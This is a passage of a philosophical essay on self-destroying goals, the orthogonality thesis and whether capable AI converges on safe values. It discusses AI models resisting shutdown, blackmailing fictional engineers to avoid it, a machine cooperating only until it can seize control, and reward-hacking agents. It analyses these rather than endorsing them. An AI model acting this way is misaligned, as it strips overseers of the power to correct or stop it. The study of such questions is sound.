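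The developers might be a problem too. Each time the AI shut itself down, they would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until the AI could do serious damage before it could reach the button. Conitzer lists four assumptions that would together guarantee that nobody ever creates a dangerous AI:

- Any AI with dangerous abilities would have more than enough ability to reach the button.
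- Before building such an AI, developers test a weaker one that can also reach the button.
- The weaker AI presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger ones.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and says that the method should not give anyone false confidence.

A less drastic proposal is to make an AI indifferent to how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on a small grid without favouring longer or shorter runs. In one of Thorstad's examples, a run lasts two moves, but the agent can gain three more by pressing a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to press the button to collect both coins. An indifferent agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same even with a thousand more coins to collect. Thorstad thinks this indifference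 gives up too much, because a longer run often lets an agent do more good.

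## Whether selection removes self-destroying goals

Self-destroying goals might die out even if they are rational. Agents that pursue them disappear, so the agents that remain should have goals that let them survive. This argument doesn't depend on a rule of rationality or a view about what is worth wanting. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an early forum post on the subject, describes the sceptical position that there is no rational reason to think that helping humanity is a worthier goal than making paperclips. Someone who makes the selection argument can accept this and still predict that paperclip machines will be scarce.

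### Land and the April 2026 essay

The philosopher Nick Land defended a bold version of this idea in blog posts during the 2010s. Omohundro had argued that self-preservation, efficiency, resources and creativity are useful for almost any goal. Land replied, in a passage quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He writes that nature has never generated a final goal "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". For example, parents love their children for their own sake, but presumably this love evolved because children whose parents cared for them were more likely to survive. Land ranks intelligence above all the other drives because it improves every other means.

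The blog *Of Machines and Monkeys* calls this account of where values come from plausible but draws a different conclusion. If nature has no purposes, people are free to choose whatever goals they like, such as the happiness of human societies or loving their neighbours. That seems right, because no one is obliged to keep using a goal as a means to survival just because it started as one.

Land also answers the argument that rational agents keep their goals. In a well-known story, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he currently opposes killing. Land imagines offering him a different pill, which would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land argues that refusing it means trusting something above intelligence, and that people who refuse will soon lose to people who accept. Gandhi could reasonably ask for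 a pill that poses less risk to his values, but Land's prediction about who will win does not depend on what Gandhi ought to do.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues for this prediction more carefully. It accepts that intelligence does not bring human morality with it and that a brilliant paperclip machine is possible, but argues that realistic training, competition and self-modification are unlikely to produce one, because a goal like making paperclips is hard to maintain. The machine must keep recognising paperclips as its understanding of physics changes, keep wanting them after it learns that the goal was an accident of its training, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. It must also compete with agents that want intelligence for its own sake and have no such burden.

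Part of this argument comes from Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis. Taylor denies that an agent divides neatly into beliefs, which change as the agent learns, and values, which stay the same. A goal refers to things in the world, and a more intelligent agent will have a different idea of what the world contains. Taylor therefore expects greater intelligence to change values, but does not expect all agents to end up with the same ones. The April essay also follows Land in claiming that values change in a particular direction, towards ever more intelligence.

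Taylor's point applies equally to survival, because "me" is as rough and human-sized a category as "paperclip". A machine that can copy itself, run in several places and rewrite half its code has to decide which of the results would count as its own survival. Philosophers disagree about this even in the case of Hedden's duplicated traveller. An agent that cared only about intelligence could ignore the question, but it would then have no objection to being replaced. If it could build a cleverer successor out of its own parts, it would have the same reason to take itself apart as the paperclip machine has. So even if Land is right about where selection leads, the resulting goal may sometimes destroy the agent that pursues it.

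The essay also cites evidence from human history. People use birth control, build monasteries and ruin their lives over chess, and an urge to explore the next valley has grown into a project to map the oldest light in the universe. The essay concludes that goals broaden as intelligence increases, so an AI is unlikely to keep a tiny, rigid goal for ever. These examples are reasonable evidence that goals change, but poor evidence that selection removes goals that don't aid survival or reproduction. Humans are the product of billions of years of selection, and some of them still become celibate monks or die for a cause.

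### A shared drive to survive

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives a biological reason to expect intelligence and goals to develop together. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself from food and other resources, and it dies if this process stops. Natural selection has given organisms internal mechanisms that reject dangerous actions in advance, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Knowledge evolved to serve the same drive to survive and grow, so animals mostly notice what matters to them.

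Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs values to judge what is relevant. Even a chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, far too many to examine. On this view, a machine with a single rigid goal and no other values could not narrow down its options well enough to turn the planet into paperclips.

This argument may show that an intelligent agent needs many small preferences to guide its attention, but they need not be preferences for staying alive. A Pacific salmon has a good enough sense of what is relevant to find its way from the open ocean to the stream where it hatched, ignoring countless other streams, and it dies soon after it gets there.

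Heylighen also mentions that people are quick to see intentions behind events that have none. Evolutionary psychologists explain this by the danger of overlooking a predator, since a false alarm wastes a moment but a missed predator can be fatal. If this explanation is correct, selection has favoured a tendency to form unjustified beliefs because it helped people survive. Selection can also work against people who make no mistake. A couple who decide against having children pass on none of their genes, but nobody would infer that they had reasoned badly. So even if self-destroying goals turned out to be extremely rare, or the agents who had them extremely short-lived, that would not be evidence that the goals were irrational.

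### What selection copies

Selection may not even make such goals rare. It favours whatever gets copied, and a trait can spread by destroying the individuals that have it. Most Pacific salmon stop eating when they enter fresh water and use up their bodies swimming upstream and spawning. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves her barbed sting in its skin, tears her own abdomen and dies. Workers of the ant species *Colobopsis explodens* burst their bodies to cover attackers with toxic fluid. These animals may not have goals in the sense that a soldier does, but their behaviour is fatal and their lineages have lasted for millions of years.

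A simple calculation shows how selection can favor machines that destroy themselves. Suppose a cautious machine makes one copy of itself in each round and survives, so that one machine becomes two. A reckless machine uses all the resources it would have needed for maintenance to make three copies, then wears out. If the copies behave in the same way and nothing else limits their numbers, after ten rounds one cautious machine will have become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 machines and one reckless machine 3¹⁰ = 59,049. All the reckless machines except those of the last generation will have destroyed themselves. A parent's survival adds one machine to its lineage, just as an extra copy would, so a machine that dies does better than one that survives and makes n copies if it makes more than n + 1.

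The honeybee makes no copies of herself, since workers rarely reproduce, but she shares many genes with the queen's offspring. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for this kind of sacrifice will spread. Roughly, it spreads if

r × b > c,

where c is the number of offspring the animal gives up, b is the number of extra offspring its relatives have as a result, and r measures how closely they are related. A worker who would have had no offspring anyway gives up almost nothing, so stinging needs to help the colony only slightly.

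The soldier on the grenade may not be related to anyone in the room. But people also copy one another's values, and armies honour such soldiers and tell recruits about them. One such death could make more people willing to die for their friends than a long, cautious life would have.

A defender of the selection argument can reply that salmon and bees support it. Their behaviour persists because it keeps their lineages going, and a goal that ended the whole lineage would disappear. This is true, but the argument began with a different claim. Goals that destroy individual agents can still survive selection as long as enough copies remain.

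### Rounds and time

A goal that does end its lineage disappears only after someone has pursued it. Until then, an agent with the goal may behave just like one that wants to live for ever, and selection cannot remove a difference that has not yet affected what anyone does. The paperclip machine, for example, maintains its body and fends off rivals as long as it has other metal to use, which might be millions of years. Similarly, selection against the fatal gene behind Huntington's disease is weak because symptoms usually begin in middle age, when many carriers have already had children.

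The April essay's argument about costs avoids this problem, because the expense of keeping the goal would slow the machine down from the start. How much this matters depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose there are as many paperclip machines as agents that want only intelligence, and that the burden of their goal makes the paperclip machines' numbers grow by a factor 1% smaller in each round. After n rounds there will be 0.99ⁿ paperclip machines for every rival:

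| Rounds | Paperclip machines per rival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |

Even a slight disadvantage is ruinous over a thousand rounds, but it hardly shows over ten. The 1% figure is also only an assumption. A machine might store a description of its goal and spend almost no effort on it until it was time to make paperclips, which would make the burden much smaller.

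If there is only one machine, there may be no competition. The essay identifies this as its crux, because an AI with a stupid goal might gain a large enough lead to disable all its rivals. It replies that the winner would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it could not fully predict. It also argues that it is contradictory to imagine an agent reflective enough to conquer the world that doesn't notice its goal was an accident of training.

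A self-destroying goal doesn't require permanent rule, which does sound difficult. The paperclip machine has to stay in control only until the last paperclip is finished, and it will not care who takes over afterwards. It can also know that its goal came from training that went wrong and still judge every proposed change by the number of paperclips that would result. The essay itself accepts that a machine may fully understand what its makers meant and not care.

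The essay's prediction can at least be tested. It would be weakened if highly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they understood the world, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence.

One commenter doubts that intelligence would win. Ants are very successful without being clever, and vast numbers of simple programs that copied themselves with few resources and adopted one another's tricks might outcompete a few brilliant ones. A reply in the same discussion points out that ants are not trying to rule the world, and that if they were, humans could change their environment faster than they could adapt. But this reply concerns who would win a struggle for control. Ants are still relevant to the question of which agents survive, because they have lasted far longer than humans have.

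If many agents compete for a long time and pass their goals on to copies, the most common goals will therefore probably be ones whose pursuit helped get them copied. Goals that quickly wipe out everyone who holds them should be rare. Selection gives no reason to expect the same of an agent that has just been built, has no rivals, or needs only one attempt to achieve its goal.

### Selection by designers

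Selection has shaped today's AI models differently from salmon. Heylighen argues that people keep technologies they find useful, and that training does something similar inside a model by strengthening responses that users like and weakening those they don't. Nothing in this process rewards a model for feeding or defending itself. Heylighen observes that if the power fails, the AI stops and does nothing to restore it. Heylighen expects such selection to produce servility and flattery rather than a desire to dominate.

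That may be too reassuring, since some models in the tests Chin reviewed resisted being switched off, though perhaps only to finish a task. Heylighen's account does explain why a model that does not value its own existence can still become common.

Designers can even favour self-destruction. A company choosing between two equally capable models would presumably prefer the one that shuts itself down when its work is done. It might then run thousands of copies of that model, and would keep making more because they shut themselves down. Similarly, chickens are by far the most numerous birds on Earth, largely because people raise them to eat.

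But designers can select only for what they can observe. If a model would destroy itself only in circumstances that never arise in testing, designers have no more opportunity to remove that disposition than natural selection has to remove a disease that strikes late in life.

Heylighen warns against giving AI agents the power to reproduce without human help. If their copies varied, the agents that spread fastest would take over, whether or not they were useful, and they might begin to compete with people for electricity. This would be much closer to selection in the wild, but it still would not ensure that any one agent tried to survive. A program that copied itself to two new computers and then erased itself from the old one might spread further than a program that stayed on the old one, because it would leave less for investigators to find.

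## What follows for the claim that capable agents converge on safe values

If self-destroying goals were irrational, people who worry about powerful AI might have some reason to relax. A machine that turned the world into paperclips and then dismantled itself would be making a mistake, and one might expect a sufficiently intelligent machine not to make it. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

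1. Capable agents are rational.
2. Rational agents reject self-destroying goals.
3. Unsafe goals, meaning goals whose pursuit would do great harm to people, are self-destroying.
4. So capable agents reject unsafe goals.

The conclusion follows only if "rational" means the same thing throughout. A capable agent is good at getting what it wants in many different situations, which requires mostly accurate beliefs and skill in choosing means. It must therefore be fairly rational in the instrumentalist's sense. But an agent can be rational in that sense and have a self-destroying goal, as the paperclip machine does. A critic needs a richer notion of rationality to rule out such goals, one that includes wanting what is worth wanting or valuing one's own existence. It is not obvious that capable agents are rational in this richer sense.

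Armstrong shows in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the wording of the convergence claim affects how plausible it sounds. The idea that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality sounds plausible, but it sounds ridiculous to say that all "superefficient algorithms" would accomplish the same task, although both descriptions could apply to the same machines.

The attempts to derive a duty to survive from the preconditions of valuing also failed. Even if every capable agent did reject self-destroying goals, that would not be enough to keep people safe, because many goals that endanger people do not destroy the agent pursuing them.

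### Harming others without harming oneself

The paperclip machine is a slightly misleading example, because its goal is fatal both to people and to the machine. A small change to the goal separates the two. Suppose the machine wants as many paperclips as possible from everything except its own body. It will still kill people for their metal, but it will be intact at the end. Whether a goal destroys its pursuer and whether it harms other people are separate questions:

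| | Harms other people | Does not harm other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Destroys the agent** | Turning everything, including oneself, into paperclips | Covering a grenade to save one's friends |
| **Spares the agent** | Turning everything except oneself into paperclips | Growing vegetables |

If an agent gave up every goal whose pursuit would destroy it, it would give up both the soldier's goal and the original machine's, but it could still keep the goal of turning everyone else into paperclips.

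A defender of the argument might reply that harming people is dangerous for an AI because they fight back. It also needs them to generate its electricity and replace its broken parts, so an AI that wiped them out would soon stop working. These are good reasons for restraint while they hold. But as Armstrong notes, an AI skilled at cooperating would stop doing so once cooperation no longer served its purpose.

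Suppose a paperclip machine's owners will let it run for 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and it makes 10 paperclips a day. It can expect to make 100,000. If it seized the world's factories it could make 1,000 a day, but the power stations would fail after a week without staff, so it would make only 7,000. It therefore does as its owners ask. Then engineers build robots that can run the power stations. Seizing the factories would now yield 10 million paperclips over the same period. If a failed attempt would mean no more paperclips at all, the machine should still try as long as its chance of success is above

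100,000 / 10,000,000 = 1%.

The machine behaved well because it needed people, and it no longer needs them. It is no less rational than before, and its attitude to people has not changed.

Even while an agent depends on people, it need not treat them well. Farmers depend on their cows but still send them to slaughter. A machine that needed a thousand engineers might look after them and be indifferent to everyone else.

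Cooperation can sometimes outlast the need for it. Schmidtz's teenager chose to become a surgeon in order to have a career and came to love surgery for its own sake, and an AI might similarly come to care about its partners. Armstrong imagines an AI with two parts, one of which threatens the other to make it work towards some goal. If the threatened part were anything like a human, it would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors. Coming to care in this way seems a more promising source of safety than an AI's fear for itself, but it depends on the AI having a psychology like ours. An AI that expected to become independent might also have a reason to avoid growing attached to people, since the attachment would later get in the way of its present goals.

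### A duty to survive and the off switch

If rationality required every agent to put its own survival first, the machine would not risk almost certain destruction for a 1% chance of taking over the factories. The requirement would make people safer in that respect, but it would also give the machine a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

A strict duty to survive would require the machine to disarm even friendly operators if it could do so safely and so remove the risk of being shut down. Suppose the chance that they will shut it down is only one in a thousand each year. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

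Gallow and Thorstad doubt that survival matters enough to most possible agents for them to fight over it. A rational duty to survive would override those doubts, because every agent would have the duty whatever its goals were. It would also undermine some proposals for making AI safer. An AI that wanted to be shut down, or that didn't care how long it ran, would be irrational. If capable agents tended to become rational, such an AI would tend to lose the attitude its designers gave it for safety.

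A weaker duty, such as Nozick's presumption in favour of life, would hardly make an agent fight its operators, but it would hardly make the agent give up a fatal goal either.

A defender could instead propose a rule that forbids an agent to destroy itself but doesn't require it to protect itself from others. Some pacifists follow something like this rule, since they would kill neither themselves nor an attacker. An AI that followed it would let its operators switch it off. But the arguments that an agent must value its own existence don't support such a rule, because the agent stops existing no matter who switches it off. The rule would also allow the AI to turn everyone else into paperclips.

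### What the orthogonality thesis does and does not claim

The claim that capable agents must have safe goals conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named. People have used that name for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an agent of more or less any intelligence *could* have more or less any final goal. A stronger claim is that the capable AIs people actually build have a substantial chance of having dangerous goals. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so we can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence. Someone who accepts the strongest version, and also thinks that the goals of future AIs will be like random draws from a vast range of mostly harmful ones, will think disaster is almost certain.

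The weakest version does not imply the others. Beethoven composed while deaf, but knowing that someone is a composer is still evidence about how well they hear. Similarly, a brilliant paperclip machine might be possible but very unlikely, perhaps because nearly all engineers want to build something else. The weakest version is still enough to refute the claim that rationality guarantees safe values.

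Armstrong defends a version close to the weakest one. The thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals concern the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent. Other goals are too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. Armstrong sets these cases aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

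A goal of destroying oneself resembles a goal of becoming less efficient, since an agent that can easily achieve it will not last long. But even an agent that exists only briefly shows that a capable agent can have such a goal, and it may last much longer if it cannot reach its off switch. The paperclip machine is an even clearer case, because it has good reason to become more intelligent and stay intact until the only metal left is its own.

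Armstrong first imagines something as powerful as AIXI, the idealised reward-maximiser, trying to design a practical AI that pursues some goal, G. Anyone who thinks that no efficient agent could have G must say that this designer would fail, and that a human society would fail too, even with a million years, enormous resources and a strong desire to succeed. They must also deny that a well-resourced society could devote itself to G, since, Armstrong adds, a society can itself pursue a goal efficiently.

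This is persuasive for most goals, including fatal ones. A society could surely organise itself to make paperclips, and people already build cruise missiles, which destroy themselves along with their targets. The fact that people will die does not stop a missile's trigger from working. Armstrong asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

Perhaps a machine's goals would change as its designers, or the machine itself, improved its intelligence. Armstrong distinguishes two ways this could limit what people can build. "Incompleteness" means that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals in certain large categories. "Convergence" means that every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals. Convergence is much harder to believe, because it would have to happen even when the designers expected it and did all they could to prevent it.

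Armstrong also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A less intelligent AI with goal G could ask the oracle about each of its options and pick the one that best achieved G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must either deny that an oracle could be built or explain why its predictions would stop working when a bad agent used them. The oracle would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to destroy itself.

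None of this shows how likely any particular goal is. Armstrong accepts that the arguments do not prove the thesis for AIs that people could build, though they make it more probable. He says that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals. Intelligence and decent behaviour could still be strongly correlated, even if neither logic nor physics required it. Selection might produce such a correlation in some circumstances, and careful training in others.

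### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the argument that AI could wipe out humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If so, the two premises cannot be combined.

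They doubt that using one notion of intelligence throughout would help. A generally intelligent AI could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do. One with only instrumental intelligence might never become dangerous, since programs that play Go far better than any human have no information about the world beyond the board.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Their opponents expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go. To have the first two thoughts, the program must step back from the game and consider a wider picture, as an adult playing chess with a small child does when she remembers that they are playing for fun and lets the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can step back so far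 would stop before asking whether its goal is worth pursuing.

Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine could certainly consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but need not reach the answer Müller and Cannon expect. Greater intelligence does not make it easier to believe a falsehood, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the machine is right to reject the claim. If it means more suffering, the machine may accept the claim and kill them anyway, because its only goal is to win at Go.

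This seems a good answer to the charge of ambiguity. To outwit people, a machine has to understand their moral beliefs, and instrumental intelligence can include that understanding. But the machine does not have to share those beliefs, just as a swindler may understand loyalty very well without being loyal.

Müller and Cannon are right, though, that people do revise their goals. Häggström suggests that this flexibility may come from confusion about what we want, and that the machine has no such confusion. Much human reflection doesn't fit that description. Someone who leaves a well-paid job to spend more time with her children may be seeing her life more clearly than before. But she already cared about her children, whereas a machine that cared only about Go would have nothing to weigh against winning.

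It is less clear that real AIs will have such simple goals. Häggström also admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip machine could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason would never have had a pure paperclip goal. This assumes that a superintelligent machine can have such a goal and keep it, which is part of what the critics doubt.

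### Seeing that an aim is not worth having

Lindenfors's question suggests a better argument that intelligent agents would give up dangerous goals. Perhaps paperclips are not worth much, and a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover this and stop. This argument assumes that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that learns them will act on them. Häggström calls these assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

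Both assumptions are common among specialists in metaethics. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, which in its strong form means that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. But Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so fewer philosophers may hold both views than these figures suggest.

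Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. Strong internalists do not deny that a professor could write excellent books on ethics and feel no inclination to behave well. They say that such a professor is not making a genuine moral judgment when calling something wrong, perhaps because the professor uses "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing to be wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. As Dung observes, this is not comforting, since classifying the machine's opinion this way does not help us predict what the machine will do.

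A realist can reply without relying on internalism. If pain is bad and paperclips are nearly worthless, a machine that sees this and is unmoved fails to respond to reasons, and so is substantively irrational. Even if this criticism is correct, it doesn't follow that the machine will change, because an agent can fail in this way and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If so, an AI that became generally intelligent might acquire moral sensitivity by default. Dung replies that being able to tell right from wrong is different from caring about it. To refute the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent cannot have or learn certain abilities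 without particular final goals.

Current training methods give some evidence against a link between capability and safe values. In reinforcement learning, designers can choose almost any reward, and the system gets better at obtaining it. Some game-playing systems learned to collect points by moving in circles forever, and did so very competently. Dung acknowledges that this may not settle the matter for a superintelligence. It is still unclear whether developers could use just any reward to train a system to do a wide range of complicated tasks in the real world.

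The realist's argument depends on the worth of an aim, whether or not the aim is fatal, so a machine that discovered the moral truth might acquire a self-destroying goal. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would happen if pleasure were the only thing that mattered. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then convert all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. Human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement, so we would all die. The machine's own body might not be the best arrangement either, and then it would have the same reason to convert itself. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe becomes hedonium. That would be good for us, but we could not count on a perfectly moral machine to agree.

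Häggström also describes a possibility between a single correct goal and unlimited variety, which he credits to Armstrong. A machine that revises its goals over time might settle on any of several final sets of goals. Designers would then have to work out which of these were good and give the machine starting goals close enough to one of the good sets. The starting goals would matter a great deal, even if the machine's own reflection accounted for most of the change.

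### What AI models' preferences can show

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes. The more capable models ranked the outcomes more similarly to one another. They also contradicted themselves less, and in the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes.

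Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models grew alike because their developers trained them on much of the same text. If so, the similarity doesn't show that agents reason their way to the same values. Not all of the shared values were reassuring, either. The larger models chose against outcomes that gave AIs coercive power, but they also chose more strongly than smaller models against future changes in their own values. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

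Later tests complicate the finding that capable models are coherent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found current models less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had reported, and suggests that letting a model reason before it answers matters more than its size. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested numerical judgments from six models and found that no model's answers fitted a single set of values in dollars. So even a very capable model may be less coherent than the argument for convergence assumes.

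In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences. The models largely agreed about which kinds of question they liked to answer, but agreed less about which jobs to do. Given free time and some tools, GPT 5.4 read astronomy news while Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns. All 20 models preferred to avoid questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome, so agreement among models does not guarantee that what they agree on is good.

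A consistent ranking may not amount to a set of goals, either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, worked out which outcomes seven models preferred, then offered those outcomes as prizes for good writing. For example, a sponsor would save certain lives if the model's essay won a competition. Judges who did not know which prize was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked prize 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 77% of the time. So the models could write better, but offering them outcomes they ranked highly did not make them do so.

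*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports the experiment closest to a self-destroying goal. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a model plays a game for points, but earning the maximum brings a penalty such as shutdown. The researchers tested eight models in six kinds of scenario. In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, the models' choices varied reliably with the intensity of the scenario, while the other 25 showed no clear relationship. A model that chose the maximum despite a threat of shutdown was not necessarily willing to die for points, since it may not have believed the threat.

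Training can also change how a model behaves when its survival is at stake. Some earlier models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to give people thoughtful advice about their own dilemmas worked about as well with far less data, and carried over better to other tests.

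These results count against the idea that a model's values follow from its intelligence alone, because the researchers changed the model's conduct without first making it more capable. Explaining the reasons worked much better than giving examples, which might encourage a moral realist, but the reasons came from a document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave. To find out whether models respond to good reasons because they are good, researchers would have to train a similar model on equally fluent explanations of worse values and see whether those carried over less well.

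Even that experiment would test only particular models trained in a particular way. If a thousand capable models were all kind, a fully rational agent with a dangerous goal might still be possible. A single capable model that kept a dangerous goal through long reflection would be strong evidence against the claim, although a defender of convergence could always say that the model was not yet rational enough.
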